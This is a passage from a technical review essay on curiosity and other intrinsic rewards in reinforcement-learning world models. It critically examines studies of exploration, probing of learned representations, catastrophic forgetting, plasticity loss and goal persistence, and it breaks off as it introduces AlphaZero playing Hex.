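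To reach a goal, the agent uses a separate model to predict the result of each possible action, then takes the action that most improves the estimated chance of reaching the goal. Kong and colleagues planned long routes through large mazes this way, using either positions or overhead images, without training a policy. In one version of the planner, the agent relied on long horizons when far from the goal and shorter ones as it approached.

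A random walker can eventually get anywhere in a maze, but a robot arm moving at random seldom picks up a cube. For manipulation, Kong and colleagues used recordings of expert behaviour, some with added noise. Curiosity should matter most in such tasks, where random actions rarely produce informative events.

### When the learned states change the reward

The maze agent always had access to its current node. When an agent has to learn its states from images, its intrinsic reward also depends on the states it learns. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) studied this by running similar rewards on two kinds of agent. A tabular agent received its position and direction and counted transitions between these states. The other used DreamerV3, which learns a world model from images and trains its policy on sequences imagined by that model.

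Both agents explored a grid containing walls, ice on which they slipped at random, and lava that killed them. They started in a corner room with a narrow exit. Mantiuk and colleagues compared a novelty reward based on visit counts, an information-gain reward and empowerment, as well as combinations of the last two. (They count novelty as curiosity too.)

The tabular agent discovered the most states when information gain was its only reward, but it also died often, because it kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. The ice kept giving reward for a while because each new slip changed the estimated probabilities, whereas a single visit to an ordinary cell almost settled the prediction and the reward disappeared. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards gave more discoveries per death than either alone, since the agent explored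 most of the grid and left the ice once it had learned that it lacked control there.

With DreamerV3, the agent seeking empowerment explored its first room but still did not get through the exit. Combining the rewards helped less than it had with the tabular agent.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained DreamerV3 agents in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. In the random worlds, walls or balls changed position unpredictably. The agents first trained on intrinsic reward alone, then moved to new worlds of the same kind, where they received only extrinsic reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in predictable worlds, and empowerment did better in random ones. Combinations of these intrinsic rewards generally did at least as well as either component alone.

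The novelty reward led to less varied observations and actions than any other reward. Mantiuk and colleagues attribute this to the changing world model. Suppose the agent has visited one corner a thousand times. If further training changes the latent state that represents this corner, the new state has a count of zero, and the agent receives the full novelty reward there again. It can then collect reward without going anywhere new. The tabular agent could not do this because its states were fixed.

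Information gain suffered from the noisy-TV problem in the random worlds because of how the researchers computed it for DreamerV3. The reward was the divergence between the posterior, which includes the new observation, and the prior. If a wall is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, a perfect prior assigns each side a probability of one half, while the posterior assigns the observed side a probability of one. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69, every time, no matter how much the agent has learned. The agent therefore stayed near its starting point and watched walls move at random. The expected information gain in the maze of Shilova and colleagues measures much the same thing, so it would probably have the same problem if their maze contained random events.

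Mantiuk and colleagues inferred these findings about the world model from behaviour. They measured rewards, deaths, the variety of observations and actions, and where the agents went, but did not probe the latent states. Tracking which latent state represented the same corner during training would test their explanation of the novelty result directly. The scores in new worlds also measure whole agents, so a higher score could come from a better world model, a better policy or both.

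### Twenty-four rewards with the same world model

Keller and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how exploration changes a world model through the data the agent collects, testing nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competence rewards. During exploration, task rewards could not alter the world model or the exploring policy.

The experiments combined the rewards with three ways of training the world model's representation. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current observation, NE-Dreamer predicts the encoding of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the encoding of the current one. The last two also discourage features from duplicating each other, which keeps the encodings from collapsing to a single value. Changing the representation loss can also change the data the agent collects, since every intrinsic reward is computed from the model's memory.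 Comparing rewards therefore isolates the effect of the data, but comparing losses does not hold the data fixed.

In the *zero-shot* tests, an agent explored without pursuing any task. A separate predictor learned the task's reward from the recorded experience, and the agent then learned a task policy entirely inside the world model. "Zero-shot" means that the agent had not practised the task in the environment, although its training did use task rewards recorded during exploration.

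After a million steps of exploration on 25 simulated control tasks with joint readings as input, many of the intrinsic rewards led to the same returns as training on the task itself. Craftax, a simplified Minecraft-like game in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, was harder. After 5 million steps of exploration from images, the best agent reached 51% of a task-trained agent's return. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family in both settings. In Craftax, the simplest curiosity reward, a forward model's prediction error, did very well, while many entropy and competence rewards were no better than random actions.

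### From standing to running

To test whether one model could serve several tasks, Keller and colleagues used a simulated two-legged walker that can be rewarded for standing, walking or running. The intrinsically motivated agents explored for a million steps. A comparison agent spent the same time learning to stand. The researchers then trained new policies for all three tasks inside each agent's world model, and expressed the gain as

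gain = 100 × (J − J_stand) / J_task

where J is the return achieved with the explorer's model, J_stand the return with the standing agent's model, and J_task the return of an agent trained on the task itself, which is about 553 for running. If the explorer's model gave a running return of 400 and the standing agent's gave 200, the gain would be about 36%.

Curiosity again gave the largest gains for walking and running. R2-Dreamer gave some of the best results with joint readings, while reconstruction worked particularly well with images for curiosity and entropy rewards. Competence rewards did much worse with images. The advantage over the standing agent makes sense, because an agent that has learned to stand still collects little data on moving legs. The walker's body and surroundings were the same in all three tasks, so the test covers new rewards but not new physics.

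In a smaller experiment with a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, such coverage was uneven. Random network distillation led to a policy that always succeeded with the microwave. None of the intrinsic rewards led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL, an entropy method, led to any success with the bottom burner (20% of attempts).

### What the Craftax result includes

In the adaptation tests, agents could practise the task after exploring. Keller and colleagues kept the world model and the stored experience but replaced the policy, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones. They trained these briefly inside the frozen model, then trained the whole agent on the task for 500,000 steps.

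The best agent in Craftax had explored with Never Give Up (NGU), a reward that multiplies novelty within the current episode by long-term novelty measured by random network distillation. It scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to match that score, 6.22 times as many.

That comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, the curious agent took 5.5 million steps to reach a score that the other agent reached in 3.11 million. Exploration saved about 2.6 million steps on this task, so it would need to save as many on a second task to make up for the steps it used. The gain comes from the stored experience as well as the model, since the agent could keep training on up to 500,000 steps recorded during exploration.

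Keller and colleagues suggest that NGU did well because its memory of the current episode complements the memory in the world model. Their implementation makes this doubtful, because the exploring policy learned from imagined sequences of 15 steps, and NGU compared each state only with earlier states in the same sequence. A memory that short could discourage the agent from going in small circles, but it could hardly keep track of materials gathered several minutes ago. Lengthening or removing this memory would show how much it contributed.

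### Is curiosity really the best family?

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity with reconstruction is the strongest combination overall, but their results for individual rewards are more mixed. The gains below are improvements over starting from scratch, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's return. Each is an average over nine adaptation settings: the walker with joint readings, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with all three representation losses.

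| Intrinsic reward | Family | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL (distance to neighbours among learned features) | Entropy | +25.8% |
| NGU | Curiosity | +23.8% |
| Random network distillation | Curiosity | +20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8% |
| MAX (a variant of disagreement) | Curiosity | +18.0% |
| Forward-model error in the world model's own features | Curiosity | +17.7% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Curiosity | +12.8% |
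| CIG (a variant of disagreement) | Curiosity | +10.7% |
| C-TeC (the temporal method of Mohamed and colleagues) | Curiosity | +0.8% |
| A variant of APT (distance to neighbours) | Entropy | −1.7% |

An entropy method has the highest gain in this list, and the two entropy methods differ by more than 27 points. APT's poor result may not be typical, because Keller and colleagues replaced the loss that normally trains its features. Among the curiosity methods, the simple forward-model error did better than the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which learns extra features for its reward. Most of the refinements did not help, apart from the episode memory that NGU adds to random network distillation.

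The researchers' summary method also favoured the larger families. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100, then averaged the best four in each family, using the representation loss that suited that family best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competence 53. But entropy has only four rewards, so its average includes even the worst of them, whereas the averages for curiosity and competence leave out the worst five and seven.

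If all 24 rewards were equally good and the ranks in each setting were random, the best four of the nine curiosity rewards would average about 60, the best four of the eleven competence rewards about 62, and the four entropy rewards about 50. Choosing the best four from each family could therefore account for roughly 10 of the 18 points by which curiosity leads entropy. It cannot explain why competence came last, since competence had the most rewards to choose from.

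The comparison between families also depends on how the rewards are classified. Random network distillation behaves much like a visit count, and NGU multiplies that reward by another measure of novelty. Classifying both as novelty rewards would put the top three entries in the table in one family. The evidence for curiosity in the narrow sense would then come mainly from forward-model error and disagreement, which still gained 18 to 20 points. It seems safer to conclude that several rewards for seeking unfamiliar or unpredictable things produce useful world models, and that the competence rewards tested here mostly do not, especially with images.

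### When more training in imagination makes an agent worse

A policy can train inside a finished world model for any number of updates without taking a step in the real environment. Keller and colleagues compared task policies trained this way for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates, averaging over seven of the best intrinsic rewards. For the walker with image observations, more updates improved the return both zero-shot and after adaptation. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the zero-shot return but made later adaptation worse. At 500,000, the zero-shot return had stopped improving and adaptation was much worse still.

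Their explanation is that the model imagines familiar situations well but lacks the transitions needed for further progress. More training then ties the policy to situations the model already covers. When this policy starts to practise, it may collect little data that would extend the model. The strongly reward-driven agents in the maze had a similar problem, because following incomplete value maps led them to avoid the places where the maps were wrong.

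The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates were trained from scratch in a frozen model, however, while those with 500,000 had trained alongside the model during exploration. Some of the 500,000-update policies' difficulty in adapting may come from having learned in earlier, worse versions of the model. The decline between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is better evidence that the amount of training matters, because neither group learned in those earlier versions.

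### Which properties does the model encode?

As with frozen transfer, we cannot tell from the returns in these experiments what a world model encodes. A high return does not guarantee accurate predictions either. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) compared the latent states that a model predicts several steps ahead with those it later computes from the real observations. It covered agents trained on task rewards and a model trained on stored data, but no curious agents. TD-MPC2, trained on task rewards with images as input, earned high returns for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, although its predictions ten steps ahead explained only about 30% of the variance in the latent states. For a version trained on 30 tasks, return and prediction quality were uncorrelated across tasks (−0.11).

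Keller and colleagues' zero-shot policies depend more heavily on the world model because they learn entirely from imagined steps. A very poor model should make them perform worse. But each imagined sequence starts from a recorded situation and lasts only 15 steps, so a policy could still do well with a model whose predictions become inaccurate over longer sequences.

Probing gives more direct evidence. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, trained a world model based on DreamerV3 for a simulated robot arm with three cubes on a table. Two of the cubes looked identical, and the cubes could differ in mass, friction or orientation. The researchers varied how the arm collected its data and then trained probes to read the cubes' properties from the frozen model. The table gives the probes' R²:

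| How the arm collected data | Cube position | Cube orientation | Cube mass | Gripper position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Curious Replay | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Plan2Explore (disagreement) | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| METRA (skill learning) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Probing skills | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The cube's position is visible in every image, and the model encoded it well whatever the arm did. The cube's mass affects the images only when the arm pushes or lifts it, which random movements rarely do. The two curiosity methods, Curious Replay and Plan2Explore, raised the score for mass from almost nothing to about 0.4, but the model encoded the gripper's position better after random actions than after either method. METRA, a competence method, did better than both on mass and orientation, although competence rewards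 had come last in the comparison by Keller and colleagues. A model can apparently encode more of the properties a researcher has chosen to probe without yielding higher returns on other tasks.

The last row is not a fair comparison with curiosity. Feng and colleagues trained the probing skills to produce different observations when a hidden property such as mass differed, using groups of recordings in which the property had the same value. The agent therefore had information about the properties that the probes tested, and the curious agents did not.

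The paper also gives no scores for an untrained model, and it describes the probes as linear in one place and as small two-layer networks in another. Neither problem easily explains why the score for mass rose from 0.03 to 0.40 while the score for position barely changed. It matters more that Feng and colleagues randomised the cubes' properties in the test recordings but do not say which policy moved the arm. If each method used its own policy, a randomly moving arm would often not have touched the cubes, and no model could have worked out their mass from those recordings. Testing every model on the same recorded pushes and lifts would show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

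## What happens to earlier concepts when an agent learns later ones?

Once a curious agent's model predicts something well, the agent explores other things, and the same network keeps training on different data. The new training may refine the features that encode the earlier concept, leave them unchanged or overwrite them. The outcome depends largely on whether the earlier concept still appears in the new data.

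### From self-motion to playing with objects

In the simulated playroom of *Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents*, a curious agent moves on in this way at least once. The room is ten units square and contains one or two blue objects from a set of 16 spheres, cubes, cones and cylinders. The agent sees through a camera and receives no extrinsic reward. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn, and push or twist any object that is in view and within two units, which the researchers call play.

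The agent has two networks, each with its own image encoder. One is called the world-model, but in the main version it is an inverse model, which predicts an action from images and the neighbouring actions. It classifies each component of the action, such as the forward speed or the force on an object, as negative, near zero or positive. The other network, the self-model, receives the two latest images and a proposed action, and predicts the inverse model's loss over the next few steps. At every step the agent samples 1,000 random actions and favours those with the highest predicted loss.

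At first the agent behaves like a random one, which has an object in play in only 0.4% of frames, so almost all its early data concern self-motion (how the view changes when the agent drives or turns). The inverse model soon learns to infer these movements, and its loss falls. Meanwhile the self-model learns to predict higher losses from play, so the agent starts to seek out objects and eventually plays in about 60% of frames. If the room contains two objects and the self-model predicts 40 steps ahead, the agent later brings both within reach and plays with them together, which it never does when the self-model predicts only five steps ahead.

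The training loss rises when the agent turns to objects, even though the agent is still learning, because the loss is averaged over the data the agent has just collected. For example, if the loss is 0.1 for self-motion and 0.6 for play, and the agent plays in 0.4% of frames, the average is about 0.10. If training then cuts the loss for play to 0.4 but the agent plays in 60% of frames, the average rises to 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28. Play is harder partly because there is more to infer. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), a companion paper on the same simulator, explains that the force and twist are set to zero whenever no object is in play, so six of the eight components of the action are then zero and easy to infer.

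The researchers' choices partly determined the order of the stages. In the one-object experiments, the self-model predicts only whether the loss will exceed a threshold, which the researchers tuned to make the agent attend to objects. They set it at 0.28, above almost all self-motion losses early in training and below almost all losses during play. Once the agent had learned self-motion, only play still counted as difficult. But the agent had to discover for itself how to find an object, approach it and keep it in view.

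### Did the agent keep what it knew about self-motion?

The researchers tested the inverse model on 4,800 recorded examples without an object in play and 4,800 with one, all collected by a random policy. For comparison, they trained a control agent in the same way but let it act at random, so it hardly ever played. They also trained simple linear models on the agents' features to detect, locate and recognise objects:

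| Test | Agent acting at random | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Forward motion, no object in play | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Turning, no object in play | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Forward motion, object in play | 90.4% | 95.9% |
| Turning, object in play | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Force on the object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Twist applied to the object | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Error in detecting an object | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Error in locating an object | 5.94 pixels | 4.36 pixels |
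| Recognising which of 16 objects is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| The same, after training with two objects | 16.1% | 39.7% |

Without an object in play, the curious agent was 0.7 points worse than the control at inferring forward motion, a gap of under two standard errors. With an object in play, it led by 5.5 points, or about eleven standard errors. These standard errors cover the choice of test examples but not differences between training runs. Haber and colleagues report separate numbers with the same pattern, in which the curious agent scored 92.3% against 94.2% without objects and 93.6% against 84.5% with them.

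These comparisons are between two agents at the end of training, but judging whether an agent has kept a skill requires comparing its performance with its own earlier performance. Haber and colleagues note that the curious agent's final error on self-motion was close to the error it had reached when its training loss first dipped, before it turned to objects. The agent had therefore kept nearly all it had learned about self-motion, and could also apply this knowledge in scenes where part of the image changes because an object is moving.

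The test of forgetting was mild, however, because the training data always included self-motion. The agent kept moving while it played, and the inverse model still had to infer those movements. In the other 40% of frames, no object was in play. A long memory cannot explain the result, since the agent ran in 16 copies of the room and each stored only about its last 250 steps.

The scores for force are less impressive than they look. If the random policy drew each component of the force uniformly between −1 and 1, and anything beyond ±0.1 counted as positive or negative, always answering "positive" would be right 45% of the time. Assuming the scores are averages over the components, the curious agent beat that by only 6 points and the control scored below it, perhaps because the control had learned that the force is nearly always zero.

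Recognition clearly improved, since guessing would give 6.25%. But the paper overstates its results in claiming that curious agents substantially outperformed the alternatives on all three visual tasks. The agent in the table tied with the control on detecting an object. A second curious agent, whose world-model predicted future features, detected objects better (0.60% error) but tied with the control on locating them. In the companion paper, the curious agent detected objects better, with an error of 0.6% against 1.2%.

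It is also unclear which encoder produced the gain in recognition. The researchers picked the best layer from either network, and a curious agent whose inverse model had a frozen random encoder still recognised 22.0% of objects, so the self-model's encoder may have supplied much of the gain. The agent that scored 39.7% was trained with two objects from the start. It was not the one-object agent at a later stage, and the paper gives no self-motion scores for it.

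### Why later training can help or harm

Let L_A be the loss for an earlier concept, such as self-motion, and L_B the loss for a later one, such as pushing objects. If both depend on the same encoder, a small training step on L_B with learning rate η changes L_A by about

−η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the shared weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the later concept also reduces the earlier loss. This is likely when both concepts need the same features. To infer how hard it pushed an object, for example, the agent has to separate the object's movement in the image from its own. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the later training does damage.

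Once the agent has fully mastered the earlier concept, L_A is at a minimum and its gradient is zero. The change in L_A then depends only on a second-order term, which cannot be negative near a minimum. Training on L_B alone can therefore harm a mastered concept or leave it unchanged, but cannot improve it on the same data. It can still help in a new setting, where the earlier loss has not yet reached a minimum. The playroom results fit this account, because the agent's learning of self-motion improved considerably in scenes with objects and not at all in scenes without them.

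A replay buffer, which stores past experience for further training, protects the earlier concept by keeping L_A in the training loss. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with agents that learned four simulated parking tasks from task rewards, for 500,000 steps each. An agent using PPO, a common algorithm that trains on fresh experience, lost its earlier skills as it learned later tasks, and so did an agent with a world model. An agent using soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains from a replay buffer, kept its earlier skills as long as enough old samples remained in the buffer.

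*The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave a sequence of tasks to an agent that combined a world model with Plan2Explore, a curiosity method based on disagreement. A larger replay buffer helped the agent remember earlier tasks but slowed its learning of new ones, and it failed to learn the tasks that were hardest to explore. In another experiment, two tasks differed only in the position of the goal. All but one run solved only one of the tasks, and the remaining run alternated between solving and failing each. The agent may need to act differently in each task when it sees the same view, so it could keep all its features and still lose the behaviour that one task requires.

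Forgetting is usually measured as performance on a task just after training on it minus performance on it after the last task. An agent that falls from 90% to 30% has a forgetting score of 0.6, and a negative score means later tasks helped. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied this measure to agents that kept training the same network on each new task, using task rewards. These agents forgot a great deal, and no later task improved performance on an earlier one. But the measure depends on the whole agent, so it doesn't show whether the encoder has lost anything.

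### Has the encoder lost the concept or moved it?

An old policy or probe can fail just because later training has changed which features encode a concept. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) therefore trains a new linear probe on the old task's data after each stage and defines representation forgetting as the drop in these probes' accuracy. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) notes that this retraining can recover much of the lost performance in image classifiers, and uses "feature forgetting" only for the loss that remains.

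*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tried to translate a classifier's new features back into its old ones with a linear map. This restored most of the accuracy of probes for the old task, but some of the loss remained with nearly every training method. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore due to features moving.

*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026) similarly examined the parts of a reinforcement learning agent. The agent, based on DreamerV3, used task rewards to learn four small grid-world tasks in sequence, such as fetching a key to open a door or finding the gaps in a row of walls. Although its replay buffer kept everything, its performance on the wall-crossing task ended at 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in the three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6. It retained the other three tasks.

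To find out what had gone wrong, Nijjer measured how well the world model still distinguished successful steps on the forgotten task from steps without a reward. The difference in predicted reward was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times what it had been just after training on that task. The model's predictions of when an episode ends stayed accurate too. But the features had changed, so a policy frozen early in training could no longer use them properly. The parts of the world model that trained on replayed data adapted to these changes, but the policy did not.

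Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the policy on imagined sequences. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not recover the skill in any of the three runs. Training the policy to imitate the best quarter of its imagined attempts recovered it in all three, within 7,500 updates and with no new steps in the environment. When the agent rehearsed old tasks this way throughout training, its average score on the wall-crossing task was about 0.82, compared with 0.37 for replay alone.

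This is strong evidence that an agent can lose a skill while its world model retains enough to restore it, although it comes from only three runs in small grid worlds. There is less support for the claim that features are completely overwritten without replay. That claim is based on an experiment in which a frozen policy scored almost nothing after the world model had trained on a second task. The policy would also fail if the features were still present but encoded differently, and only a newly trained probe could distinguish the two cases.

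An earlier concept may also survive in familiar scenes but fail in others. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, fine-tuned Pi0, a large pre-trained robot model, on sequences of tasks. The model learned from demonstrations, not from reward or curiosity, and replayed 1,000 frames from each earlier task. In familiar scenes, average forgetting was between −0.04 and 0.03. When the researchers changed the lighting, camera angle or object layout, among other things, it rose to between 0.16 and 0.48, depending on the set of tasks.

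Probes for the position of the object the robot was handling helped explain the failures. A probe trained on familiar scenes did worse on altered ones than always guessing the average position, but a probe trained on the altered scenes could recover the position. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the information was still there but no longer lined up with the features used in familiar scenes. This mismatch appeared at nearly all checkpoints, though, so on its own it does not explain why success in altered scenes fell as training continued.

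### Losing the ability to learn

Later training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loss of plasticity as a decreasing ability to fit a changing data distribution. Plasticity loss differs from forgetting, but in severe cases both occur together because the features that encode earlier concepts stop responding to the input.

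In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked this process in agents trained with PPO on task rewards. They ran a batch of observations through the policy network, collected the outputs of its last hidden layer in a matrix, and computed the feature rank, which is the smallest number of directions that together account for 99% of the squared size of the features. For example, a matrix with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5 has a feature rank of 2, because the squares add up to 126.25 and the first two make up 99.01% of that.

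The rank fell in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight experiments with simulated bodies. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and with three of the four bodies. More training passes over each batch of experience sped up the decline. In the worst cases, every neuron in the last hidden layer was dead, meaning it output zero for every observation. The policy then gave the same action probabilities in every situation, and no probe on that layer could have recovered any concept.

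PPO limits how far each update can change the policy, but this does not prevent such a collapse. Moalla and colleagues found that the limit becomes ineffective as the features deteriorate, and that the damaged networks can no longer recover. An extra loss that discourages large changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons made the collapse less severe. Recovery may depend on the algorithm, since *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports that a collapse in rank can be reversed in SAC with many updates per step.

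An agent can still represent an earlier concept after a moderate fall in rank. In the example above, a concept encoded along the third direction would not count towards the rank, but a linear probe could still read it. Features can also deteriorate while the return stays steady. In *AltNet* (2025), the number of inactive neurons in a SAC agent rose steadily and a related measure of rank fell, even when performance at first looked stable. Periodically resetting the network reversed the rise in inactive neurons.

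Researchers do not agree on what causes plasticity loss. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names changing data and targets as the most likely cause but calls the exact mechanism unclear. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) has since derived two mechanisms mathematically, one of which is that gradients weaken.

If changing targets are the cause, curious agents should be especially vulnerable, because their intrinsic reward keeps shrinking in places they have explored. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found this vulnerability in an agent exploring a U-shaped maze without task rewards. The agent learns to cancel the output of a fixed random network wherever it has been, and seeks places where its own output does not yet do so, much as in random network distillation.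 As training went on, more and more of its neurons became dormant (almost inactive), and it eventually stopped reaching new parts of the maze.

Soft resets prevented this. At fixed intervals, the agent moved its weights a little towards new random values θ₀:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

Stronger resets (larger λ) led to wider exploration. But moving weights towards random values can also weaken what they encode. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore reset only the exploring policy and the network that estimates future novelty, not the task's critic. They measured dormant neurons and coverage but did not test whether any earlier concept remained after the resets, which would matter for an agent that uses a single encoder for everything.

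### Goals that persist through later training

Earlier learning does not always fade when an agent trains on a new goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used task rewards to train agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze seen from above. Some agents then trained for the same length of time on a second object. The 108 agents covered every combination of 12 first goals and 8 second goals, plus the agents trained on only one goal. Brown and Young measured each agent's preferences by placing pairs of objects in new mazes and counting how often it reached each one first.

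The preferences were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent preferred in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time, excluding near-ties. Agents still favoured the colour and shape of their first goal after training on a second goal that had neither feature. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents valued that feature more strongly and valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

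A simple model reproduces all of these effects. It gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a target. If every feature is equally easy to learn, the update is

w ← w + [(v* − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²] φ

where w lists the values, φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for the others, and v* is the target. Starting from zero with a target of 1, the model gives these values:

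| Training goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, red is already worth 0.5 when training on the red cross begins. Red and cross split the remaining half of the target equally, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the order swaps the values of the two shapes.

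Brown and Young fitted a richer version, in which some features are easier to learn and similar features affect each other, to 298 agents. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that treated both stages as simultaneous, 0.204 for one that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for random guessing. So earlier training mattered a great deal, but the order of the stages usually made little difference.

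The experiment trained each agent only once and measured what the agents preferred rather than what they encoded. An agent that ignores diamonds may still encode them, so these results cannot be used to rank encoders.

### Choosing which concepts to keep

An agent could also decide explicitly which concepts to keep. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose a criterion that they call representational empowerment. Edits to the agent's own representation, such as adding or removing a concept, take the place of the actions in ordinary empowerment, and the resulting representations take the place of the next states. For a sequence of edits U starting from a representation z, it is the largest achievable value of

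I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z)

where Z_T is the representation after T edits. If four edits reliably lead to four different representations, this is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two of those representations may allow the agent to reach exactly the same goals. In that case only three outcomes differ in practice, and a version of the measure that counts reachable goals gives about 1.6 bits.

The agent keeps a library of concepts that it carries from one environment to the next. A component called the curator proposes a new concept, and another component tests it by carrying out plans that use it. Some tests check whether the agent can now reach goals it couldn't reach before, and others, called regression probes, check that it can still reach the old ones. Between environments, the curator removes concepts that have proved unreliable, redundant or too specific to one task. In a shared encoder, by contrast, an earlier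 concept may be lost as a side effect of training on something else.

Dai and colleagues first compared the criterion with human choices. Seventy people had to discover how magical flasks affected one another, and at each step could observe them in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer observations were noisier. Over the tasks, their use of medium detail rose from 35% to 46%. Representational empowerment predicted the level of detail people chose better than information gain or ordinary empowerment did, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask they chose to change.

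In simulations of the same task, choosing representations by this criterion contributed more to transfer between tasks than choosing what to explore did. In planning tasks where a language model proposed the concepts, the agent built libraries that were smaller and generalised better than those of competing methods, and removing the criterion eliminated the advantage. These concepts are symbols or settings that a program can add and delete one at a time. In a visual encoder, a concept may be spread over many features that also encode other things, and it is not obvious how to make the same edits.

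### What a direct test would need

A researcher could test whether later learning erodes an earlier concept in a curious agent by scoring the agent at every checkpoint on one fixed set of labelled images that it never trains on. The checkpoints should run from before the agent has learned the concept until well after the later skill appears. For self-motion in the playroom, each example could consist of two successive images and the movement between them. Half the examples should include moving objects, because the robot experiments of Ruiz and colleagues show that a skill can survive in one setting and fail in another.

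Running two probes at each checkpoint would distinguish lost information from moved features. The new probe is retrained each time on the current encodings. The old probe is trained once, just after the agent masters self-motion, then kept fixed. Suppose the score is 60% before the agent learns self-motion and 95% just afterwards, and that much later the new probe scores 90% and the old one 55%. The encoder has then lost 5 of the 35 points it gained, and the rest of the old probe's fall comes from features that have moved.

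Testing whether an agent has retained a concept requires a probe score from before it learned the concept. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) describes an image classifier whose probe accuracy on one task quickly fell back to its level before training on that task. That level was still well above chance, so without the earlier score, the network would have seemed to retain some of what it had learned.

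The experiment also needs control agents, because longer training alone can make a concept harder to read. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a network on recorded goal-directed behaviour and found that linear probes for subgoals got worse when training ran past 100,000 steps, although no new task had begun. One control could be a curious agent trained for just as long in a room without objects. If its self-motion score falls equally far, learning about objects is not the cause. Another control could play with objects while staying still, which would remove self-motion from the later data.

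The playroom experiment came close to this test by scoring the inverse model on fixed self-motion examples throughout training. But the model's output layer trained along with the encoder, so the score could not distinguish features that stayed the same from features that changed while the output layer adapted to them. Saving the encoder at each checkpoint and training the two probes afterwards would distinguish these cases without changing how the agent learns.

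## Do agents encode a concept before or after they can use it?

To find out whether encoding or use comes first, researchers need to probe an agent and test its behaviour at many points in training. They have come close to this by following labelled concepts through the training of agents that play Hex, chess and Sokoban. The Hex and chess agents learned from winning and losing games against themselves, and the Sokoban agent learned from a task reward, so none of these results come from curiosity-driven agents.

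### How AlphaZero learns Hex

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game cannot end in a draw. Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero agent that plays on a 9-by-9 board. When it moved first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong specialised program.

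AlphaZero, a system that DeepMind developed, has two parts. A network receives the board and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Monte Carlo tree search then tries out promising moves and replies, uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and outputs improved move probabilities π. The network trains on finished games by minimising

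(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a penalty on large weights, where z is the actual result. It therefore learns to predict the winner and to imitate the search.

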